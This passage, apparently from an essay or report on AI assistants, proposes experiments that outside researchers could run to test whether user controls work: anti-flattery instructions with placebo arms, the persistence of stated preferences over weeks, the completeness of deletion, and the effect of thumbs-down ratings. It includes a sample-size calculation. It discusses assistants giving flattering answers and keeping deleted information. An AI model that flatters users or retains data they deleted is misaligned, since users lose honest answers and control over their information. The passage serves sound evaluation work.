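Outside researchers could test the instructions users give an assistant more easily than a feed's buttons, because they can ask the same questions from every account. One group of accounts would have an instruction such as "Point out weaknesses in my plans". A second would have an unrelated instruction of similar length, since any added text might change the answers, and a third would have none. Judges who didn't know which group an answer came from would look for the requested criticism and for side effects,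 such as invented problems.

The number of answers matters. Suppose an instruction reduces the share of flattering answers from 30% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

answers in each group, on different questions. A user who tries the setting three times could easily miss an effect of that size, or see one that isn't there.

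A placebo test would have to involve the company or a separate app built for the study. Volunteers would get a "less flattery" setting that works for a random half of them and, like Mozilla's placebo button, does nothing for the rest. Researchers should measure the assistant's answers as well as the volunteers' satisfaction. They would need to tell volunteers in advance that some settings might not work.

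Tests of repeated use should last weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026) is a useful model because both groups got the same basic instructions for each day's conversation, and only the personalised group's assistant also got guidance on using personal information. A test of persistence could add a stated preference on the first day and check whether the assistant still follows it after a day, a week and a month. Some accounts would be used only for chats about unrelated subjects, while users of the others would occasionally act against the preference. Comparing them would distinguish forgetting from a response to new behaviour.

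The same accounts could test deletion. Half would share a fact and then delete it everywhere, and the other half would never mention it. If judges could tell the two groups apart from the assistant's later answers, the deletion would be incomplete.

Ratings are harder to study from outside. Researchers could use one set of accounts to give every flattering answer a thumbs-down, then see whether those accounts later got less flattery than others. This would show whether ratings affect the rater's own assistant, but not how they affect the next model. To find that out, a company would have to train two versions of that model, one with the ratings and one without, and compare how they behave over months of use.
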